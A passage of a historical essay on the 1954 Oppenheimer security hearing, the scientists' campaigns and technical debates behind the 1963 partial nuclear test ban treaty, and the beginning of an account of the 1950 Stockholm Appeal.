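On April 6, 1954, McCarthy told a television audience that the government had delayed the hydrogen bomb for 18 months, and asked whether traitors were responsible. Eisenhower replied the next day that there had been no delay. On April 12, the Atomic Energy Commission opened a hearing on the charge that Oppenheimer had delayed the bomb.

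### The hearing

The hearing was an administrative review of a security clearance, with looser rules than a trial. Nichols had written that the allegations raised questions "until disproved," so Oppenheimer had to clear himself. Under Eisenhower's 1953 order, the test was whether Oppenheimer's employment was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security." Gordon Gray, a university president, chaired the three-man board, which also included Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist.

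Strauss chose the board and hired Roger Robb, a trial lawyer, to present the case against Oppenheimer. Before the hearing, Robb spent a week going through the files with the board members, without the defense present. The commission took eight days to clear Robb to see secret documents. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, first decided against seeking a clearance. When he changed his mind in late March, the commission told him it was too late. Nichols refused every document that Garrison requested in February. Robb then had some of them declassified in the hearing room and used them to expose errors in Oppenheimer's testimony. The board also read about 3,000 pages of files that the defense never saw.

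The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and one agent carried at least 273 reports from the wiretaps to Strauss or Robb. The bureau evidently also had an informant at the Princeton institute Oppenheimer directed, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*.

Forty witnesses testified between April 12 and May 6. Edward Teller, a physicist who had led the wartime work on the hydrogen bomb, gave some of the most damaging testimony. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an edited transcript (Polenberg 2002), records him saying that he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more." Teller did not call Oppenheimer disloyal but distrusted his judgment, which is a good reason to choose a different adviser. Rabi told the board that if the government did not want Oppenheimer's advice,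 it could stop consulting him.

Another witness, David Griggs, described a group of four scientists, one of whom had supposedly nicknamed it ZORC after the initials of Jerrold Zacharias, Oppenheimer, Rabi and Charles Lauritsen. On April 30 a witness testified that colleagues had turned against the hydrogen bomb, and Robb asked whether they had talked to Oppenheimer, according to the transcript in the Atomic Energy Commission's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954). Robb treated Oppenheimer's success at changing colleagues' minds as suspicious, although scientists routinely try to persuade one another.

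### Loyal but a security risk

The board reported on May 27. All three members found that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets, according to a news dispatch in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Gray and Morgan still recommended against restoring his clearance, citing a serious disregard for security requirements, susceptibility to influence, disturbing conduct in the hydrogen bomb program and a lack of candor in his testimony.

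The majority of the hearing board accepted that Oppenheimer had neither openly opposed the hydrogen bomb project nor refused to cooperate after Truman decided to pursue it. But they thought the work would have gone faster with his enthusiastic support. Time's *The Atom* quotes their conclusion that "whatever the motivation, the security interests of the U.S. were affected." The majority also worried that he had used his influence on matters that went beyond technical judgment.

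The board had rejected the influence and loyalty charges, so on this point only the policy charge remained. The board treated that charge as a reason to bar Oppenheimer from secrets, though it had little evidence for it. The hydrogen bomb design that supporters wanted to rush in 1949 did not work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one in March 1951, and the United States exploded its first device in November 1952, nine months before the first Soviet thermonuclear test. The board could only guess whether more effort would have produced the right idea sooner.

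The complaint about Oppenheimer's role was fairer in principle, because a scientist can use technical prestige to win a political argument. But the commission had asked the committee whether to build the weapon, and that was never a purely technical question. Garrison asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a later board might weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program."

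Evans, the dissenting member, pointed out that the commission already had most of the same derogatory information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. He thought Oppenheimer had become less of a risk since then. Martin Sherwin, in his foreword to McMillan's *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2018), quotes Evans calling the decision "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country."

### The commission's reasons

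The commissioners made the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Sterling Cole, who chaired the congressional atomic energy committee, would not look into the case if the commission upheld the board but might hold hearings if it cleared Oppenheimer. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) voted four to one against Oppenheimer on June 29, a day before his consulting contract expired.

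Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the Atomic Energy Commission's majority opinion. They wrote that Oppenheimer had been entitled to his 1949 opinion on the hydrogen bomb and that neither they nor the board had attached importance to it. That is hard to reconcile with the board's report, which listed his conduct on the hydrogen bomb among its grounds. The majority relied instead on "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and on associations with Communists that went far beyond prudence. Zuckert explained separately that the combination of incidents had persuaded him.

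Thomas Murray agreed with the outcome for other reasons. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Murray (1954) held that sincere moral opposition to the bomb did not make a man a security risk, and that the government could not command enthusiasm. But he defined loyalty in government service as obedience to the security rules, and found Oppenheimer disloyal by that definition. This charge is much broader than the usual charge of disloyalty, since it would also apply to someone who lied to protect a friend.

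### The false statements

The strongest evidence against Oppenheimer concerned a conversation in the winter of 1942–43. His friend Haakon Chevalier, who taught French at Berkeley, told him that another man could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited about eight months to report it. He then falsely told Colonel Boris Pash of military intelligence that there had been three approaches instead of one, and for almost four months he refused to name Chevalier. He admitted under oath that the story was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies" and that his silence had impeded the investigation. He stayed friends with Chevalier and saw him in Paris in December 1953.

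The case against Oppenheimer is serious and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the hydrogen bomb. A government can only investigate attempted espionage if the people approached report it promptly and truthfully. A junior scientist who invented a story about being approached would probably have lost his clearance, and the majority had good reason to think the laboratory's director should meet at least the same standard.

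Smyth (1954), a physicist and the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer, called the lie inexcusable. But he noted that Oppenheimer had told the FBI in 1946 that the story was false, had repeatedly expressed regret, and had done nothing similar in the 11 years since the lie. The majority gave five other examples of false or contradictory statements, and Smyth answered each one.

| What the majority alleged | Smyth's reply |
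|---|---|
| Oppenheimer testified that he would not have supported the return of his former student Rossi Lomanitz to the bomb project if he had known that Lomanitz was a Communist who had disclosed information. He had told security officers both facts in 1943. | His memory failed him. He had sent the letter of support to the officer with whom he had discussed both facts. |
| In 1943 he asked what the Communist official Rudy Lambert looked like, although he had met him at least six times. | The charge depends on a garbled transcript. |
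| In 1950 he told the FBI he had not known that Joseph Weinberg was a Communist until it became public. He had said so to an officer in 1943. | This charge depends on a garbled transcript too. |
| He testified in secret about the Communist past of the physicist Bernard Peters, then contradicted himself in a letter to a newspaper. | The letter defended a scientist's right to teach despite his politics, and he sent Congress a copy. |
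| He left Seaborg's letter on the hydrogen bomb out of the 1949 report and later said he had not known Seaborg's view. | Seaborg had offered tentative thoughts and raised no objection at the next meeting. Oppenheimer had left the letter in the files he gave the commission. |

Smyth's answers on Peters and Seaborg are convincing. His answer on Lambert is weaker, because a garbled transcript may still be right about the main point. But in 1943, when the information mattered most, Oppenheimer had told security officers about Lomanitz's and Weinberg's Communist ties.

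Smyth and the majority disagreed mainly about the purpose of a clearance. The majority wanted exemplary character, while Smyth asked only whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets. He found no sign that Oppenheimer ever had, despite years of surveillance. He wrote that the security system was "nothing to worship" and that a man who protected his secrets had shown essential regard for it. Smyth's test fits the purpose of a clearance better. It would still count lies to investigators against a person when they bear on whether that person would report the next approach from someone seeking secrets.

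The Atomic Energy Commission unanimously cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, when its members, including Strauss, already knew about Chevalier. Oppenheimer had since visited Chevalier, and Eisenhower had tightened the standard for clearance, so the different decision in 1954 was not necessarily a pretext, although Oppenheimer had also disagreed with Strauss throughout those seven years.

### The decision of 2022

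On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department inherited the commission's nuclear weapons work, vacated the 1954 decision. She said in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) that the commission had used a flawed process that violated its own regulations, and cited evidence of bias that emerged later. Her order found the violations "material to the fairness of the proceeding."

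Granholm did not rule on the merits of the security case, so her order does not change the finding that Oppenheimer lied about the Chevalier incident. It does weaken some other findings. The Seaborg and Lomanitz contradictions arose when Robb confronted Oppenheimer with records from years earlier, and a fair procedure would have let his lawyers prepare him for those questions.

### The advisers who remained

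Oppenheimer never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. Scientists objected at once. The council of the American Physical Society declined to judge whether he met the commission's requirements, but protested that the main new charges arose from advice the government had asked him for. Bush warned that the case would stifle opinion. The commission gave future witnesses another reason to be careful when it published the transcript, after Gray had told those testifying more than 30 times that the commission would not take the initiative in releasing any of it.

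The advisory committee's membership had changed before the board reported. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) still listed Oppenheimer and four others who had signed the 1949 advice. The committee's minutes (General Advisory Committee, 1954) show that by May 27, 1954, Oliver Buckley and Rabi were the only signers who remained. The others had left before the hearing, so the hearing can't explain their departure.

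Rabi was now chairman of the General Advisory Committee. He had called the hydrogen bomb evil in stronger words than Oppenheimer used, Griggs had named him as a member of ZORC, and he had testified in Oppenheimer's defense. The commission brought no charges against him. His case suggests that opposition to the bomb was not enough to end a career in government. Oppenheimer was more vulnerable because he also had a record of Communist associations, had admitted lying, and had an enemy running the commission.

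Rabi's General Advisory Committee continued to give Nichols unwelcome advice. According to damaged minutes of one meeting, it told him that it could find no reason to continue an accelerator project, and he agreed to reconsider. Its members liked the technical approach of a program to develop nuclear-powered aircraft, but Rabi said they would not comment on its military value. In 1949 the committee had told the commission that a class of weapon should not exist. We can't tell from one meeting whether the hearing made advisers more cautious, but limiting their answer to technical questions was certainly safer. The committee also put "personnel security policy" on a list of matters to report to the commission.

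Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war, publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but spent part of 1952 at the laboratory helping to develop it, once a workable design existed. He testified for Oppenheimer and kept his own clearance. No one could easily accuse him of obstructing a weapon he had helped to build, and he could argue against later ones with full knowledge of how they worked. Bethe and Rabi both later joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, where they pressed for a ban on nuclear tests.

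## The scientists of the nuclear test ban, 1957 to 1963

While Bethe and Rabi worked inside the government, other scientists campaigned publicly for a test ban or discussed it with Soviet colleagues abroad. Senators accused these other scientists of serving Moscow's purposes.

The campaign began with fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), which recounts the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), reports that in 1954 fallout from a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry that year, predicted that more people would die of cancer if tests in the atmosphere continued. Edward Teller, who wanted to continue them, replied that cigarettes shortened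 lives far more than fallout did.

Both men could be right, because Teller was comparing the risks to one person while Pauling was counting deaths worldwide. An added risk of one in 100,000 would mean almost nothing to a smoker, but among three billion people it would cause 30,000 deaths.

### Pauling's petition

In January 1958 Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition from scientists urging an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. An early count found 9,235 signatures, including those of 37 Nobel laureates. About two-fifths came from socialist countries, where scientists had little reason to fear signing because Moscow also wanted a ban, but 2,875 Americans signed too. The total reached 11,021, from 49 countries, according to *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960), an issue of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter.

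On June 21, 1960, SISS called Pauling to testify, with Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, presiding. The senators wanted the names of the people who had helped him circulate the petition. He refused because he believed the names "would be used for reprisals." *Anti-Test Campaign*, a news dispatch, reported that he invoked no constitutional privilege. Witnesses could lawfully decline to answer by citing their right not to incriminate themselves, but the public often took that as an admission of guilt. Because Pauling relied only on his conscience, he could be prosecuted for contempt of Congress.

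The senators gave him until September 15 to comply. He sued to stop them, but the district court held that it could not review the Senate's order, and the appeals court also turned him down. He appealed to the Supreme Court, and the subcommittee postponed its deadline. On October 11 he testified for four hours and still refused to name his helpers. The senators released him from the subpoena without deciding whether to seek a contempt citation, FAS reported.

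*The Case of Dr. Pauling*, a defense of the subcommittee, argued that a Communist never acts simply as an individual, because the party answers to a hostile foreign government. It added that the subcommittee already had evidence of Communist infiltration of the test-ban movement. If party officials had organized the petition, Americans had good reason to want to know. But a list of helpers would not have shown who directed them. For that, the senators would have needed evidence of instructions or money, and Pauling said he had written the petition himself. Everyone on the list, Communist or not, would also have risked being questioned in public and then fired, as earlier witnesses had been.

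In March 1961 the subcommittee accused Pauling of "consistent pro-Soviet bias," according to The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961). The senators also said that Communists had exploited the petition for the "Kremlin's fraudulent peace offensive." That may have been true, but it would not show that Pauling helped them.

Time raised a better objection, pointing out that the genetic effect of fallout was still an open question, while Pauling had said without qualification that more tests would mean more seriously defective children. Other scientists could dispute his claim without knowing who had collected the signatures.

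### SANE and the exclusion of Communists

SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, began with a meeting of 27 people in New York in June 1957, called by Clarence Pickett of the Quaker American Friends Service Committee and Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*. The group concentrated on an international test ban and soon became the largest and most prominent peace group in the country, according to Pace University's history of the disarmament movement. Its supporters included the theologian Paul Tillich, the pollster Elmo Roper, the lyricist Oscar Hammerstein II and Pauling.

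SANE's supporters were attacked despite their respectability. In 1958, shortly before a series of American tests in the Pacific, Time's *How Sane the SANE?* complained that they ignored the evidence on fallout. It added that the "sworn enemies of religion, liberty and peace itself" were telling them to oppose the tests. The passage gave no evidence that anyone in SANE took instructions from Moscow, only that both wanted the tests to stop.

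In 1960, a few days before a SANE rally in Madison Square Garden, Dodd subpoenaed one of the rally's planners, who belonged to a SANE chapter on Manhattan's West Side. He suspected that Communists had infiltrated the New York organization. SANE's national leaders chose not to fight him. That November they ended the charters of the New York groups and set up new neighborhood committees. The Harvard Crimson reported that Cousins said SANE barred Communists and also anyone "not free to apply the same standards of independent criticism" to other countries as to the United States.

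The decision divided the organization and did not end the accusations. Some supporters resigned, and many New York groups resented having to apply for new charters, according to Pace University's history. In 1961 the subcommittee's chairman, James Eastland of Mississippi, made new charges against SANE. H. Stuart Hughes, a Harvard historian and SANE sponsor, said the senators wanted to discredit the whole peace movement by linking it to Communism.

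SANE's political director, Sanford Gottlieb, could at least tell reporters that the organization had already dealt with the situation Eastland described. Cousins and his board wanted the American establishment to take them seriously, and this answer probably mattered more to editors, donors and officials than to Eastland. But EBSCO's reference article on SANE calls Cousins's response to Dodd "confused" and says it damaged the group's early success.

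Cousins's standard was reasonable. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in August 1961, a Communist bound by party discipline would have had to excuse tests that a group opposed to all testing would have had to condemn. But SANE's leaders applied the standard under pressure from a senator, and they made every New York group reapply, whether or not it had any Communists. SANE could have adopted the same rule in 1957, when it would have looked like a principle rather than a concession.

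### Pugwash and its investigators

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell appealed to the world's scientists to meet and discuss what science meant for mankind's future. Albert Einstein signed the appeal just before he died. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist, offered his estate at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and American, British, Soviet and other scientists met there in July 1957. They held four more conferences in Canada and Austria by the summer of 1960. Eaton paid for three of the five.

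Eaton also became politically controversial, and spoke of the conferences as if they were his own. In September 1960 the three American organizers, Harrison Brown, Bentley Glass and Eugene Rabinowitch, corrected him in a letter to *The Washington Post*. They said that a committee of three Americans, three Britons and three Soviet scientists ran the conferences. The committee had raised most of the money for one meeting from other donors, accepted only secretarial help from Eaton for another, and declined even that for the next one, in Moscow. They thanked him and said he could attend only as a guest. They also planned to propose a new name, but people went on calling the meetings Pugwash.

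The SISS staff published a 139-page analysis of the conferences in 1961, and the Federation of American Scientists reprinted its 15 conclusions. Several of them were true or plausible:

- Eaton sympathized openly with Soviet policies.
- The Soviet Academy of Sciences, which worked under Communist Party discipline, chose the Soviet delegates.
- Those delegates had more political and military experience than the Americans, who attended as individuals.
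- The organizers had not published the full proceedings in the United States, although they had sent them to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev.

Organizers could have answered these points by preparing the American delegates better and publishing the proceedings. The staff went further and concluded that the meetings generally tended to weaken American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression. They said that the American delegates in general did not clearly understand how the international Communist conspiracy operated, but did not accuse them of working for Moscow. A scientist could not refute this by proving that he was honest, just as Lattimore could not have refuted Diana Trilling's judgment of him that way. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee returned to the subject in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964).

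### The route through government

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee under James Killian of MIT. Its members gave Eisenhower views very different from Teller's. Early in 1958 Killian asked Bethe to chair a panel to study whether the United States could monitor a test ban. The panel included members from the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department.

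The Bethe panel reported in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, supported by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions as small as one or two kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) Its members thought a ban would bring the United States small risks and large political advantages. They also warned that if both countries kept testing, the Soviets would quickly erode America's technological lead. This was the reverse of the policy charge, since the panel thought continued testing, rather than a ban, would help Moscow.

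Teller answered that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating. Richards and Zavales add that it made political judgments without including a diplomat. The panel also had very little data, because scientists had recorded signals from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a ban, first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to about 2,300 miles, the distance to a station in Alaska. Neither figure was very informative, because the Alaskan record that day contained many other signals of about the same size.

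Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect tests before the diplomats negotiated. Khrushchev first objected that a test ban was a political question but then agreed, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Washington's choice of delegates reflected its own divisions. Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban, Robert Bacher moderately favored one, and the chairman, James Fisk, was considered neutral, so critics had little basis for calling the delegation a peace lobby.

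The experts agreed that they could readily detect explosions in the atmosphere and the oceans from signs such as sound waves and radioactive debris, but underground explosions were harder. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 20 to 100 events a year.

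Both delegations recommended a system based on Penney's plan and called it technically feasible. Skeptics focused on the remaining 10 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* calculated that two to eight times a month, one side might have to suspect the other of breaking the agreement. But Eisenhower thought the result good enough to offer negotiations and a one-year halt to American tests if the Soviets also stopped testing. The talks opened on October 31.

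### How the ground reveals an explosion

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves. The fastest, the P-wave, travels through deep rock much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the P-wave should first move the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. In 1958 the experts accepted this "first motion" test as the only way to tell explosions from earthquakes.

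The test had two weaknesses. A weak signal can disappear in the background noise, so a seismologist can't always see which way the ground moved first. And at most stations a technician could make an upward motion appear as a downward one on the record by swapping a few wires, so the Western delegates refused to rely on stations run by the country they were monitoring.

American underground tests in October 1958, in the Hardtack II series, made underground explosions look harder to identify. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that, according to the new data, the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, instead of five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, testified that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions.

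The Soviets rejected these conclusions, and late in 1959 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to argue over the data. They disagreed most sharply about the relation between an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude *M*. Romney fitted the measurements with *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, using base-10 logarithms. The Soviets left out some of the data and proposed *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

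The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was mainly about smaller bombs. For one kiloton, Romney's formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. That difference mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000.

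Barth found that every scientist's position on the instruments matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to have a ban. Barth found no instructions telling the American scientists to disagree with the Soviets and no sign that the Soviet scientists were insincere. The data were thin enough for honest people to read them differently, and each side's expectations probably influenced how it read them.

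Later evidence supported the optimists. At the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan, seismologists found that a one-kiloton explosion registers a magnitude of about 4.45, higher than either formula predicted, though the scales may not match exactly. By the early 1970s they had also concluded that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes they might mistake for five-kiloton explosions was about zero a year.

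Seismologists had also found a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions. When the two produce P-waves of the same size, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. Seismologists began to publish this result in 1963, too late to affect the treaty. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the Geneva network.

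### The big hole

This later success did not answer Teller's complaint about deliberate cheating. At his suggestion, physicists at RAND worked out how a country might hide an underground test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. A bomb exploded in a tight hole crushes and permanently displaces the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to do this, so the rock flexes and springs back, and the waves are much weaker.

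Albert Latter of RAND and his colleagues calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could reduce its seismic signal by a factor of up to about 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would then look like a one-kiloton explosion, which the Geneva network would usually miss.

Latter opposed a test ban. Bethe supported one, but at the Geneva meeting in 1959 he joined Latter in explaining the theory to the Soviets. He later wrote that they seemed stunned by an idea that implied Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The head of the Soviet delegation, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked Fisk whether Latter had come "to help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?" After several meetings the Soviets accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Bethe presented the best technical argument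 against the policy he supported, so his opponents could not easily accuse him of hiding its risks.

Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, also responded to the new doubts by appointing a Panel on Seismic Improvement under Lloyd Berkner. In March 1959 it found that setting off an explosion in a large cavity would probably reduce its apparent size only tenfold. The panel proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake regions, and about 100 seismometers at each manned post instead of ten. The added seismometers would make the signal 1.5 to 2.5 times stronger relative to the noise. The panel also asked for about $18 million a year for seismology, which had been receiving about $0.7 million from the government.

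The Defense Department's research program, Project Vela, paid for much of this. It included a network of about 125 standardized stations, most of them outside the United States. The stations recorded earthquakes as well as bombs, and the data helped geologists establish that the earth's crust is made of moving plates.

Other American scientists tested decoupling directly. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* describes their plan for the Cowboy experiments, which included eight chemical explosions in two spherical cavities in salt and nine tightly packed explosions for comparison. The results supported the theory but suggested a decoupling factor below 300. The first nuclear test of decoupling, called Sterling, took place in 1966, three years after the treaty. A 0.38-kiloton bomb exploded in a cavity with a radius of 17 meters that an earlier nuclear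 test had left in salt. Adushkin and colleagues report that the signal was 70 times weaker, although the cavity was too small for full decoupling.

The table shows how large a 10-kiloton explosion would appear under each estimate, if the signal grows in proportion to yield.

| Estimate | Signal weaker by | 10 kilotons would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Latter and colleagues, theory, 1959 | 300 times | 33 tons |
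| Berkner panel, 1959 | about 10 times | 1 kiloton |
| Romney, testimony to Congress, 1963 | 200 times | 50 tons |
| Sterling test, 1966 | 70 times | about 140 tons |

Latter had overestimated the effect, but the Berkner panel had underestimated it by more. Decoupling works, and the practical question is whether anyone could dig the cavity in secret. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) uses a cavity about 50 meters across, a kilometer down in salt, for a one-kiloton test. The volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, so 10 kilotons would need a cavity more than 100 meters across, and Latter's 300 kilotons would need one about 335 meters across. American engineers struggled to build even a small one openly. In 1962 they planned a cavity for a 100-ton test and expected the construction to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had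 spent more than that and had not started building it.

Governments still argue about decoupling. In February 2026 an American official said that a magnitude 2.75 event near China's nuclear test site in June 2020 was almost certainly an explosion. NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports that another said China had used decoupling to hide it. China denied testing. The head of seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organization, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that only one station had recorded the signal, which was weak and could have been natural. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that on September 30 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled test and improve its detection methods.

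### From inspections to a partial ban

Seismographs could not identify every event, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to Soviet territory. Moscow regarded the inspectors as spies. The two sides bargained for three years over the number of inspections. Washington asked for 20 a year and had come down to between eight and ten by the end of 1962, while Khrushchev offered two or three.

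By then American scientists expected only 10 to 15 unexplained events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. If there were 12 and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would have a 25 percent chance of catching a single secret test, and nine would have a 75 percent chance. But if five of the 12 were secret tests, three inspections would have an 84 percent chance of catching at least one. Khrushchev's three inspections were therefore a better check on repeated cheating than they seemed. Neither three nor nine inspections would help catch a decoupled test that no station had detected.

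Opponents of a ban had a stronger argument in the moratorium. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing late in 1958. On August 31, 1961, the Soviets abandoned the moratorium and began a huge series of tests that they had clearly been preparing for some time. American laboratories were not ready, partly because officials had not let them buy even cable, since that might have looked like preparation. A panel under Bethe, who supported a ban, found that the Soviets had made sizable gains and had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. This is good evidence for the policy charge against a halt without inspections.

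In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, which negotiators called black boxes, as an alternative to inspectors. The Soviet government took up the idea and agreed to let foreigners help install the stations. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three and wanted them to replace inspections altogether. The talks ended in January 1963 without agreement. The SISS staff could have pointed out that the proposal suited Moscow's wish to keep inspectors out, but the proposal also led Moscow to offer to allow foreign-monitored instruments on Soviet soil, which it had reason to dislike.

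President Kennedy also had to persuade the Senate, where any treaty needed a two-thirds majority. Teller told Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. By the spring of 1963 a comprehensive ban probably could not pass, even if Khrushchev accepted the number of inspections Kennedy wanted.

The two governments settled their argument over verification by leaving most underground tests out of the ban. In July Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the West had offered the year before. Each side could watch for those tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty included no provisions for inspectors or control posts. American, Soviet and British negotiators finished it in Moscow within ten days. Underground tests remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing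 country's borders.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty on four conditions:

- an extensive program of underground tests
- modern nuclear laboratories and research
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere if the Soviets cheated
- better means of detecting violations

Kennedy accepted all four. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and favored a test ban, called this "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament."

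Teller told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that by approving the treaty, senators would have "given away the future safety of this country." The director of the Los Alamos laboratory supported the treaty on condition that underground tests continued. Bethe supported it as a first step, though he regretted that it was not comprehensive. In September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

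### Pressure and expertise

The treaty banned the tests the public feared but allowed testing underground. In 1962 the nuclear powers tested more weapons than in any other year, and fallout rose sharply around the world. Some scientists warned that the milk supply might need protection from radioactive iodine. A treaty meant mainly to stop the arms race would have started with underground tests, because weapons designers could continue their work there. The emphasis on fallout suggests that Pauling, SANE and the doctors and biologists who shared their worries influenced what the governments banned.

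The scientists also influenced the negotiations in a way they can't have intended. Gerald Johnson, who ran tests for the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote that concern about fallout led his colleagues to develop underground testing. In 1956 they had waited up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. Once the laboratories could test underground, the military could accept a ban on atmospheric tests and still develop new weapons.

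The American and Soviet governments became more willing to compromise only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. American strategists had also become less interested in very large warheads, which reduced the need for atmospheric tests. Public pressure doesn't explain the treaty's timing, because Pauling and SANE had already been campaigning for five years.

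Government scientists provided technical evidence and advice that the campaigners could not. In 1958 the Conference of Experts established that monitors could readily detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, so senators who distrusted Moscow could later vote for the treaty without relying on Soviet promises. Advisers like Bethe also gave two presidents an informed alternative to Teller's views.

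But the experts' influence also worked against a comprehensive ban. Eisenhower had let the technical question come first, so every new doubt about the data became a reason to wait. Some of those doubts were well founded, but Romney's estimate that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for nuclear tests was not. No seismologist could say how much risk of cheating the country should accept, which was the political question Khrushchev had raised at the start.

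Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize on the day the treaty took effect, Richards and Zavales write. According to EBSCO, SANE shrank faster than before because it had lost the issue that attracted most of its members. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

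## Peace campaigns accused of serving Moscow, 1951 and 1982 to 1983

In 1951, nine years before senators questioned Pauling about his petition, federal prosecutors charged the leaders of another petition against nuclear weapons with failing to register as agents of a foreign organization, and took the case to trial. In 1982 President Reagan said that foreign agents had helped create the campaign for a nuclear freeze, and the FBI and a House committee examined the evidence. The Soviet government had tried to use both campaigns, so in each case people disputed whether it controlled the Americans who ran them.

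### The Stockholm Appeal

In March 1950 the leaders of the Partisans of Peace, an international peace organization, met in Stockholm. Their president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Communist and Nobel laureate in chemistry. They issued a short appeal demanding a ban on atomic weapons and strict international control to enforce it. The appeal added that the first government to use such a weapon would commit a crime against humanity.

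Moscow had good reason to want this. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only seven months earlier, and Truman had just ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Dougherty writes in *Left Out in the Cold* (2003) that Soviet leaders hoped a peace movement would help prevent an American attack, especially a nuclear one. They also wanted to recruit sympathizers in the West and take control of the peace movement from non-Communists, who might criticize Soviet actions.

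The evidence of Soviet direction is strong. The British Foreign Office, relying heavily on the Cominform's own documents, concluded that the movement was controlled by the Cominform, the body through which Moscow coordinated Communist parties. In *‘A Divided Soul’?*, a study of the American lawyer O. John Rogge, Deery calls that view essentially correct. He finds that the Partisans did want peace, but on Soviet terms.

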